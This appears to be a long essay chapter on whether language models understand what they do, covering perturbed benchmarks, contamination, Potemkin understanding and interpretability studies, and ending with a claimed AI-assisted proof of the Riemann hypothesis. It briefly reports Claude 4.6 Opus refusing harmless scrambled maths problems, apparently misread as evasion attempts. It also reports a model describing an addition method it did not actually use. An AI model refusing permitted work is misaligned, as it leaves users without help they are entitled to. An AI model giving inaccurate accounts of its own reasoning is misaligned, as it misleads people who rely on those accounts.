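The challenge went unsolved for several years. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat guessing scored 57.1% on the original set of 285 examples in 2018. A year later, a version of the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1%, about as well as people. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that several systems had passed 90% by 2019. The successful systems were language models with extra training on problems of this kind.

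That extra training makes the scores harder to interpret, because a system that practises on thousands of similar sentences can learn which words tend to go together. For example, one test sentence reads "The doctor treated the patient because he was ill", and its pair ends "because he was on duty". "Ill" often appears near "patient" and "on duty" near "doctor", so a system can solve both from word associations without knowing what doctors do. The parade example is harder to solve this way, because protesters are mentioned near violence whether somebody advocates it or fears it. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* argues that systems exploited weaknesses in the test without showing the intelligence it was supposed to require.

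Researchers tried to remove such clues from WinoGrande, a much larger collection, by filtering out sentences that word associations gave away. Models came to do well on that too. *WinoWhat* (2025) then paraphrased the WinoGrande sentences, and every model it tested scored lower. Scores fell even on a part of WinoGrande that wasn't in the models' original training text. The study concludes that memorisation can't be the only cause, though it allows that developers may have used the sentences in later training. The paraphrases might also be more awkward than the originals, in which case people would do a little worse on them too.

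Porada (2025) examined what pronoun tests can establish in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a thesis that includes the study "Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task". Levesque's challenge was based on the assumption that anything able to handle its difficult pronouns could handle ordinary ones too. Porada found that this doesn't always hold for language models. The models did well on standard tests, but slight changes to the context often caused failures we wouldn't expect from a person.

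The defeat of the challenge doesn't prove that the systems of 2019 understood nothing. A score of 90% is far above what a system would get by ignoring the changed word, so the models used that word somehow. But the score may overstate how often they got both halves of a pair right. If every mistake falls in a different pair, a system with 90% accuracy gets both halves right in only 80% of pairs.

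### School problems with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, and turned them into templates with gaps for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways, producing 5,000 new problems that took the same steps to solve as the originals. They then tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved examples first.

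The scores varied more than one would expect if the models were applying the right method. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 problems than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the new ones, which could be because their training data included some of the originals. But scores barely fell for some models, including GPT-4o.

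Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. In a longer version, the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A third version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes the answer $18. Scores fell as the problems grew longer, and the researchers took this as a further sign of pattern matching. It is weak evidence, because longer problems have more steps where a mistake can happen, and schoolchildren would find them harder too.

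The irrelevant clauses, like the one about small kiwis, lowered scores the most. Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, a model trained to reason step by step, declined significantly. Most models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models tried to "replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data" rather than reason logically.

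Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models for the effect of changed names and numbers, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant fall in accuracy. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the 2024 paper had said the range hadn't increased much. Once the team adjusted for the larger numbers, the fall was no longer significant in four of the eight.

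The remaining failures had different causes. The model phi-2 stopped doing worse on the new problems when it wrote a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic, which suggests that it knew the method but couldn't do the arithmetic itself. Gemma-2b improved when it had to list the quantities before solving the problem, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Only two models failed in ways that Długosz and colleagues could not explain except by patterns learned from training data.

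Their results don't rule out a weakness in the other 12 models. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so the test could easily miss a real fall of four or five points. They also left out the irrelevant clauses, so their criticism doesn't apply to the kiwi problem. But even a real fall in the score isn't enough to show that a model fails to understand the problem.

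### What newer models do

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. The table gives four models' scores in percent, with heavily altered problems weighted more.

| Version of the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 94 | 89 | 72 |
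| Reworded | 97 | 92 | 87 | 69 |
| Misspelled or garbled | 99 | 94 | 85 | 47 |
| With irrelevant sentences | 97 | 95 | 68 | 73 |

Rewording and irrelevant sentences barely affected the two stronger models. If they had relied on familiar phrasing, their scores should have fallen as it became less familiar. However, the added sentences differed from those used in 2024, and some may have been easier to ignore than a clause containing a number that a model could wrongly subtract.

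When a problem described something that couldn't be true, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini flagged it only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise carried on with the arithmetic. Phi4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, flagged it 47% of the time. Golsefid had instructed the models to return a number, which may have discouraged flagging. But under the same instruction they flagged more than 90% of problems that left out essential information, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation. The models seem to have detected missing information more reliably than impossible premises.

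Results for models released since then are uneven. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on scientific tasks that took several turns of conversation. Average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.2% when the researchers altered the tasks in 13 ways. The drop is modest, and 83.2% is still far above what a system that relied on familiar wording would score.

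*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found a much larger drop in accuracy when models had to predict the output of a short program. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time with the published inputs, but its accuracy fell by 19.5 points when the researchers changed them. Someone who can follow a program should be able to follow it with other inputs too. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs than on the originals, which suggests that the new ones weren't simply harder. This makes it more likely that GPT-5.2's near-perfect score came partly from familiarity with the published inputs, though memory alone can't explain its 80% accuracy on the new ones.

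### Defining a concept and using it

A questioner can also keep the subject and change the task. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and it did so correctly. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers named such failures after Potemkin villages, fake fronts built to look like real settlements.

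Their argument is about why examinations work for people. Someone who wrongly thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a teacher can catch the mistake with a few questions. People misunderstand a concept in only a small number of ways. To put this formally, let *f* be a person's way of sorting examples into right and wrong uses of the concept, and *f*\* the correct way. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every *f* that people actually have,

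f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S ⟹ f = f\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. If models can misunderstand it in ways that people never do, a model can answer the same questions correctly and still get the concept wrong, so passing an exam that works for students wouldn't show that the model understands.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

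| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example under given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

For the first rate, the researchers doubled the share of errors because a model could get half of those yes-or-no answers right by guessing. A score of 1 therefore means no better than chance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the doubling for making the numbers look bigger. But the post's corrected table understates the other two rates, because it halves them too even though the researchers hadn't doubled them.

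The post's stronger objection is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The researchers didn't give the tasks to people, so we can't say how much of the 28% or the 40% is peculiar to machines. They do offer examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, no human who understood the concept would make, and some are convincing. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did.

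Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the complaint that defining a concept is too easy a test. They also required models to classify several examples correctly, then checked whether the models could answer ten more questions, and found only modest improvement. But answering all ten correctly is a demanding standard, because a model that gets each question right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

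The tasks also differ in how well they test understanding. People can understand a sonnet without being able to write one, so failure to produce an example may reflect a lack of skill. Rhyme is an awkward test for a system that learned from written text, where "cough" and "though" look alike but don't rhyme. Deciding whether an example fits is the fairest task, and the models got it wrong about a quarter of the time.

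In a separate test, the researchers had each model create an example of a concept and later asked it, in a new conversation, whether the example fitted. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, did so in fewer than 2%. Frequent contradictions are worrying even without a human comparison, because a person who understands a concept shouldn't often reject their own examples of it. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models graded their own answers to questions they had written, so better reasoning didn't remove the problem in every test.

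The models in the paper are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the tests on current ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) provides the nearest later evidence. It gave models subtly falsified definitions of technical terms. One correct definition said that a backup component should start up when a failure occurs in the main component, and the false version left out "in the main component". All the models missed the fault in 69 of the definitions. Sometimes a model noticed the problem while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. A hurried engineer might also fill in the missing phrase without noticing, so some of these errors may be ordinary charitable reading.

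### Contamination and the gaming problem

Test questions, or close copies of them, often end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of a published test and could work out 80% of the rest. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. It would score about 80%, its real ability, on new questions of the same difficulty.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The questions were reworded or changed to refer to things indirectly. With indirect wording, accuracy fell most in law and ethics, where many of the questions had already appeared on the web, as we would expect if the models had memorised the answers. But legal questions also depend on exact wording, so a small change may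 make them harder or even change the right answer.

New questions are the best protection against memorised answers. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their literary examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. An unsolved problem is safer still, since it has no answer to memorise. For older questions, looking for exact copies in the training data isn't enough, because a model can also learn the answer from a translation or a forum discussion.

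The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a broader difficulty in judging whether AI systems can feel anything, which they call the gaming problem. When biologists look for signs of pain in a crab, they can be confident that the crab didn't learn those signs from human writing. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including descriptions of pain, so it can reproduce the signs whether or not it feels anything.

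A model can show signs of understanding without understanding, for example by picking up a physicist's tone without learning the physics. Removing test questions from the training data wouldn't prevent this, because signs of understanding occur throughout human writing. A model can learn these signs from people who show them, or from raters who reward them, without intending to deceive anyone.

Perturbation tests are less exposed to this than conversation because they depend on whether the answer is right, but they aren't immune. The kiwi problem has been public since 2024, and a developer could train a model on thousands of problems with pointless clauses. If the model learned to ignore all such clauses, it would pass the 2024 test but wrongly include rotten kiwis in Oliver's total. Similarly, when people practise for IQ tests, their scores go up but become less predictive of how well they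 will do at anything else.

### When people would fail too

Failure on an altered question is evidence against understanding only if those who understand would usually answer it correctly. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect such variable results from a schoolchild who really understood mathematics, but they compare the models with an imagined child. In the problem about counting kiwis, a real child might also subtract the small ones, having learned that every number in a school problem matters. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) calls it odd to test models on problems that most people couldn't reason through without mistakes.

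People can score poorly on paraphrase tests too. Wahle reports that people identified machine-paraphrased plagiarism with 78.4% accuracy for Wikipedia articles and only 55.7% for scientific papers, while specially trained language models reached 89.6% and 66.5%. The people tested could presumably understand an encyclopedia article, so a poor score on a difficult paraphrase test doesn't show that the test-taker can't understand text. People can also miss an impossible premise, for example by reading "more people have been to Russia than I have" without noticing that the comparison makes no sense.

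Models can also fail because of how a question is presented. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing words or writing a problem in a zigzag across a grid. They always told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while some smaller models lost about half.

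The smaller models often failed at unscrambling the text, not at the mathematics. Models receive text as tokens, so breaking words into single letters turns a familiar sequence into an unfamiliar one. On one set of problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. The problems were the same, so a lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain the drop. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

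Studies differ on how much spelling errors affect accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points when it reasoned before answering, and attributes this partly to the way misspellings change the tokens. Golsefid found almost no effect on the older o4-mini. The results probably differ partly because Golsefid discarded garbled problems whose meaning had changed. If a typing error removes the information needed for the answer, a wrong answer shows only that the question could no longer be answered.

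### Tests that leave less room for shortcuts

Yes-or-no questions are a poor choice because a model can do well by favouring one answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) uses puzzles in which a model must decide whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Models could get high scores by saying "yes" too often, so the study required any model that said "yes" to supply an arrangement that met every condition, which a program then checked. Producing a working arrangement by luck is much harder than saying "yes".

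Another method is to change the rules so that remembered answers are wrong. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes school problems in which ordinary symbols get new meanings, with different rules for each problem. The plus sign, for instance, might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2", so 44 + 58 becomes 100. People would make mistakes on such problems too, so a fair test would need human scores for comparison and would let both people and models use a calculator.

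Matched versions of one problem are probably the best design for general use. A system that can't tell which clauses matter, and decides at random whether to subtract, would get both the small-kiwi and rotten-kiwi versions right one time in four. On ten such pairs about different things, its chance of a perfect score would be 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. A system that understands the problems but slips on 5% of the questions would get all 20 right 36% of the time. A perfect score would therefore favour understanding over that form of guessing by more than 300,000 to 1, while a perfect score on the ten plain versions would favour neither.

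That huge ratio applies only to a system that guesses. A better shallow system could learn to subtract when it sees "rotten" and not when it sees "smaller". The examiner can test for this with endings that no one has used before, such as kiwis that a goat ate, that Oliver lent to his sister, or that somebody autographed. A system with a long enough list of words could still pass. But if it keeps giving the right total for endings its designers never thought of, the list has to cover most of the ways someone can end up with fewer kiwis, and knowing those is a large part of understanding the problem.

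## What is found inside the models

Anyone can check DOCTOR's script to see why it gave a particular reply, but a language model's file contains only billions of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to discover what those numbers do. Even a perfect score on the kiwi problems would leave open whether a model works out what happened to the fruit or matches words against a very long list. In principle, interpretability research could settle that question.

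### Reading a model's activity and changing it

One way to study a model is to read information out of its activations, the numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. To find out whether a model registers negation, for example, researchers would:

1. Run thousands of sentences through the model, some with a negation and some without, and record the activations.
2. Train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell from the activations alone which sentences contained a negation.
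3. Test the probe on new sentences, and compare it with a probe for the same network with random weights.

If the first probe does much better, the trained model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. When a user types "I am not unhappy", DOCTOR stores "not" as part 4 of the remark. A probe of the computer's memory could therefore detect the negation every time, even though none of the replies uses part 4.

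To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations partway through the computation and see whether the answer changes as expected. In DOCTOR, deleting part 4 from memory would leave the reply the same, but replacing "unhappy" with "sick" in part 5 would make the program print that it was sorry to hear the user was sick. Damage to almost any part of a network can spoil its answers, so in a convincing experiment researchers predict the new answer and compare the effect of their change with the effects of random changes of the same size.

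### A board recovered from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used both methods on the small model that learned Othello from lists of moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, so a game looked like a sentence of up to 60 words. The lists included no description of the board, not even that C4 is next to B4.

The model's first choice of move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves. There are far too many possible games to memorise. As a further check, the researchers trained a copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and the copy's error rate on test games was still 0.02%.

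The probes were trained to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when probes were applied to a network with random weights. These probes were small neural networks, which raised the worry that they were computing part of the board state themselves. Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% wrong. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a simple probe could recover the board if it was trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

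Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one square changed, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of mistakes, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions can't have appeared in training, so the model must have been computing its moves from the altered board.

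Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, and concluded that all of them recovered the layout of the board. But a model may keep only as much of the board as it needs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained an Othello model a little further to output the whole board. It often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. This can be consistent with the earlier result, since an error rate of 1.7% means about one wrong square on a board of 64.

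### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Othello has a small board and strict rules, but researchers at Anthropic studied a model that people talk to, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), they first built a more readable copy of parts of the network. Single units in the original tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the copy approximates them with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, the researchers traced how features affected one another and the answer. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing activations in the original model.

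The model completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, a word that doesn't appear in the prompt, and that these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A model that had only memorised that Dallas and Austin go together could give the same answer without the step through Texas.

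| Change inside the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the features for Dallas | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace the features for Texas with those for California | Sacramento |

The last change is the most informative. The researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, leaving the word "Dallas" unchanged. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain. This answer depended on an intermediate conclusion about which state Dallas is in.

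The tracing also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The inference through Texas and this shortcut operated in parallel, and both made the correct answer more likely.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar intermediate step in a medical question. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and the model proposed asking about changes in her vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't name the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead proposed asking about her appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem. DOCTOR also asks questions, but nothing in the program corresponds to a diagnosis that its next question could test.

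Some features also work across languages. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the model used many of the same features each time. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. ELIZA, by contrast, needed a separate script for each language. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as active as usual before the answer changed. This shows that the features can control the answer, but they may be only part of what normally determines it.

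### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet by comparing the man's hunger to a starving rabbit's. A model that produces one token at a time might seem unable to look ahead, and the researchers expected to find something like that: Haiku would start the second line without a plan and search for a rhyme when it got to the end.

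Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into the model while it was completing 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. The planned word also affected the words before it, for instance by making "like" more probable as the start of a comparison.

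The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or their tools may have missed it. Choosing "rabbit" as a rhyme early also doesn't require knowing much about rabbits. But the result refutes the argument that a next-token predictor can't plan beyond the next token. Models learn to predict one token at a time, and planning later words can improve those predictions.

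### The model's account of its own addition

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the size of the total and another finds its last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got 95, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers also traced how Haiku produced 95 in that conversation and found the same two routes.

The explanation described a correct way to add, but not the way the model had added. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its own way of adding as training adjusted its weights. People often can't say how they do mental arithmetic either. But asking a model how it reached an answer can't establish whether it used a sound method.

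Parts of this unorthodox method are surprisingly general, and the model uses them even in text that doesn't mention addition. One feature handles the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. It was also active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was published 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

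### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined arithmetic in four other models, including two versions of Llama 3, and found no general procedure like the one children learn. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the units of that kind, did most of the computation for each of the four basic operations.

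Most of these units follow a simple rule. When the model calculates 226 − 68, for example, one unit becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more probable. Other units respond to features of the numbers, such as whether the first one is even. No single unit computes the answer, 158. The model produces it because many units each make it slightly more probable. The researchers call this collection of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

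Switching off all the units that followed a given rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Switching off the units for several relevant rules at once lowered accuracy much more.

Narrow rules can be powerful in combination, so the models' reliance on them doesn't show that they can't do arithmetic. A rule that favours results from 150 to 180 leaves about 30 candidates. Adding a rule that favours results ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule could pick one of them. These rules also respond to the values of the numbers, unlike a keyword rule that ignores most of what a user types.

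This method's weakness is that it doesn't guarantee the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that when the model got a sum wrong, plenty of relevant rules usually applied, but their effect was too weak to produce the correct number. Carrying digits, by contrast, works for every sum as long as the person doing it doesn't make a slip.

The study covers only sums that the models answered immediately, without written steps. The models treated each number up to a certain size as a single token, so a model that splits numbers into separate digits might work differently. And because the researchers chose which types of rule to look for, they could have missed patterns that don't make sense to people.

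### Getting lost in Manhattan

A model with an accurate internal map should be able to cope when it is forced off its usual route. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions for routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The models' next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from a model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

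Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why legal moves are weak evidence that a player knows anything about the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, someone who picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

A better test compares two routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination. Since the taxi is in the same place, a model should accept the same onward routes in both cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model trained on shortest paths scored 0.10. Detours also made its routes less reliable. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with the legal turn the model rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%.

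Another model, trained on random routes through the streets, did better but still scored only 0.50 for consistency. The map the researchers reconstructed from its routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering Manhattan's street plan. They also gave chatbots puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

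In a reply published in September 2026, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the taxi models and found a very good map in the one trained on random wanderings. They changed its internal record of the taxi's position to a different corner, one turn from the destination. In 200 test cases, the model's next turn was correct for the new corner 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted the record of a random corner. They also found an internal compass pointing to the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

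Beckmann and colleagues traced most of this model's illegal turns to errors about where the taxi was. The model stores thousands of corners in overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current corner is weak, the pattern for another corner can interfere, and the model may choose a turn that would be legal there. This happens most often late in long journeys when the taxi is still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training. Strengthening the signal for the correct corner raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

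The same methods gave very different results for the models trained on other kinds of route. In the detour test, the researchers forced the taxi to take the legal turn it was least likely to choose three-quarters of the time, as long as it could still reach the destination.

| Training routes | Corners that researchers could read out reliably | Connections between corners read out correctly | Success in the detour test |
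|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with random variations | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random wanderings | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The reply therefore corrects Vafa and colleagues about one model and supports them about the others. A model can have a good map and still lose track of its position, so mistakes alone don't prove that the map is bad. Even so, the detour test clearly separated the models with poor maps from the one with a good map before anyone had looked inside them, whereas checking for legal turns on ordinary routes hadn't separated them at all.

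### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues asked a similar question about physics. They trained a model on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of where planets would go next were almost perfect. Newton explained such orbits with the force

F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet instead of its position. They then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions.

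The formulas made no physical sense. In one sample of solar systems, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which would mean that gravity doesn't weaken with distance. Four other samples each produced a different formula. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relied on separate rules of thumb rather than a single law.

The test was harder than it looks because the model received only positions. A planet's mass has hardly any effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the data contained little information about that mass, which is part of the formula. But a model that had learned how gravity works should at least have found that the force depends on distance.

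Kepler's ellipses also predicted orbits well, although Kepler didn't know about the force that produces them. In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues reported in *From Kepler to Newton* that models can learn either the ellipses or the force, depending on how they receive the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the model had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the model would learn to recover from small errors.

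When the new model could use 100 past positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly. When it could use only the last two, they could read the force almost perfectly. The model with the longer history made better predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would end up with Kepler's description. An ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be next year, but not what would happen if another star passed close by. Someone who understood why planets move as they do could work that out.

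This result doesn't show that Vafa and colleagues were wrong about their own model. Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by giving every sun the same mass, and they relied on probes. Probes can show that the activations contain information about the ellipse or the force, but not that the model uses it to predict the orbit.

### What remains of the comparison with ELIZA

DOCTOR's label for family words is also a simple intermediate representation. If someone gave "boat" the same label as "mother", a remark about "my boat" would get the reply "Tell me more about your family." Interventions can therefore work on DOCTOR too, which shows that a representation can affect a program's answer without amounting to understanding.

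The important difference is how a representation combines with others. DOCTOR's family label selects a reply from one short list. In Haiku, the features for a state and for a request for a capital combined to produce that state's capital, and this still worked when researchers substituted California. The taxi model combined a corner with a destination to choose a turn. Both models draw conclusions from what they represent, in the limited sense that when one premise changes, they produce the conclusion that now follows. So Weizenbaum's remark that explanation dispels the magic doesn't fit every case. It fits DOCTOR, but the answer "Austin" looks more impressive once we know that it doesn't depend on a memorised phrase alone.

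Not every answer is produced this way. Haiku also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which resembles the word associations that solved some Winograd schemas. Because the same network contains both this shortcut and the inference through Texas, Beckmann and Queloz assign their tiers of understanding to mechanisms instead of whole models. To assess a particular answer, we need to know which mechanism produced it.

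Researchers can rarely explain how a model produced a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it revealed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They published successful examples, which they warn are a biased sample. Nikankin and colleagues could account for 96% of a model's performance with the parts they had identified, but only on arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" that the model already got right. Researchers have clearly explained very little of any model's overall behaviour, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

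Someone who has just read a chatbot's reply therefore can't look up how the model produced it. But they can ask a question for which the possible mechanisms would produce different answers, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas would be if Dallas were in California. The inference leads to Sacramento, whereas the shortcut would still give Austin.

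## Whether models draw valid conclusions and show where their knowledge ends

The answer "Austin" appears all over the web, so it is a weak test of reasoning unless researchers look inside the model. Weizenbaum preferred the teacher's test of whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, which works best when nobody has written the conclusion down. Altered school problems nearly meet that condition. Language models met it much more clearly in 2026, when they solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so their training data can't have contained the solutions. Weizenbaum also wanted a program to reveal what it had misunderstood instead of hiding it, and the leading models differ widely in how well they do this.

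### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln(x) for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, amounts to saying that this estimate is never far off. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the limit at roughly √n for primes up to n. For a million that is about 1,000, and the actual error is 129. (Aaronson meant his title ironically, and had to add a note for readers who took it at face value.)

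On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) traces the argument to a method that proves a related hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method limits how many points a curve can have by finding a polynomial that is zero several times over at each of them. For example, x² is zero twice at x = 0, a repetition called multiplicity. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every point, there can be at most ten points.

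Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the range of primes under study. Alpöge chose the approach. He says he had two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a comparable setting for the primes, where Claude went well ahead of him.

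In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge didn't just type "Solve Riemann" and wait. As far as Marcus can tell, current AI couldn't have found the proof without an exceptionally talented mathematician to guide it. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is less sure how to divide the credit, and suspects in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Alpöge's successes reflect both his skill with AI systems and his access to better models and more computing power.

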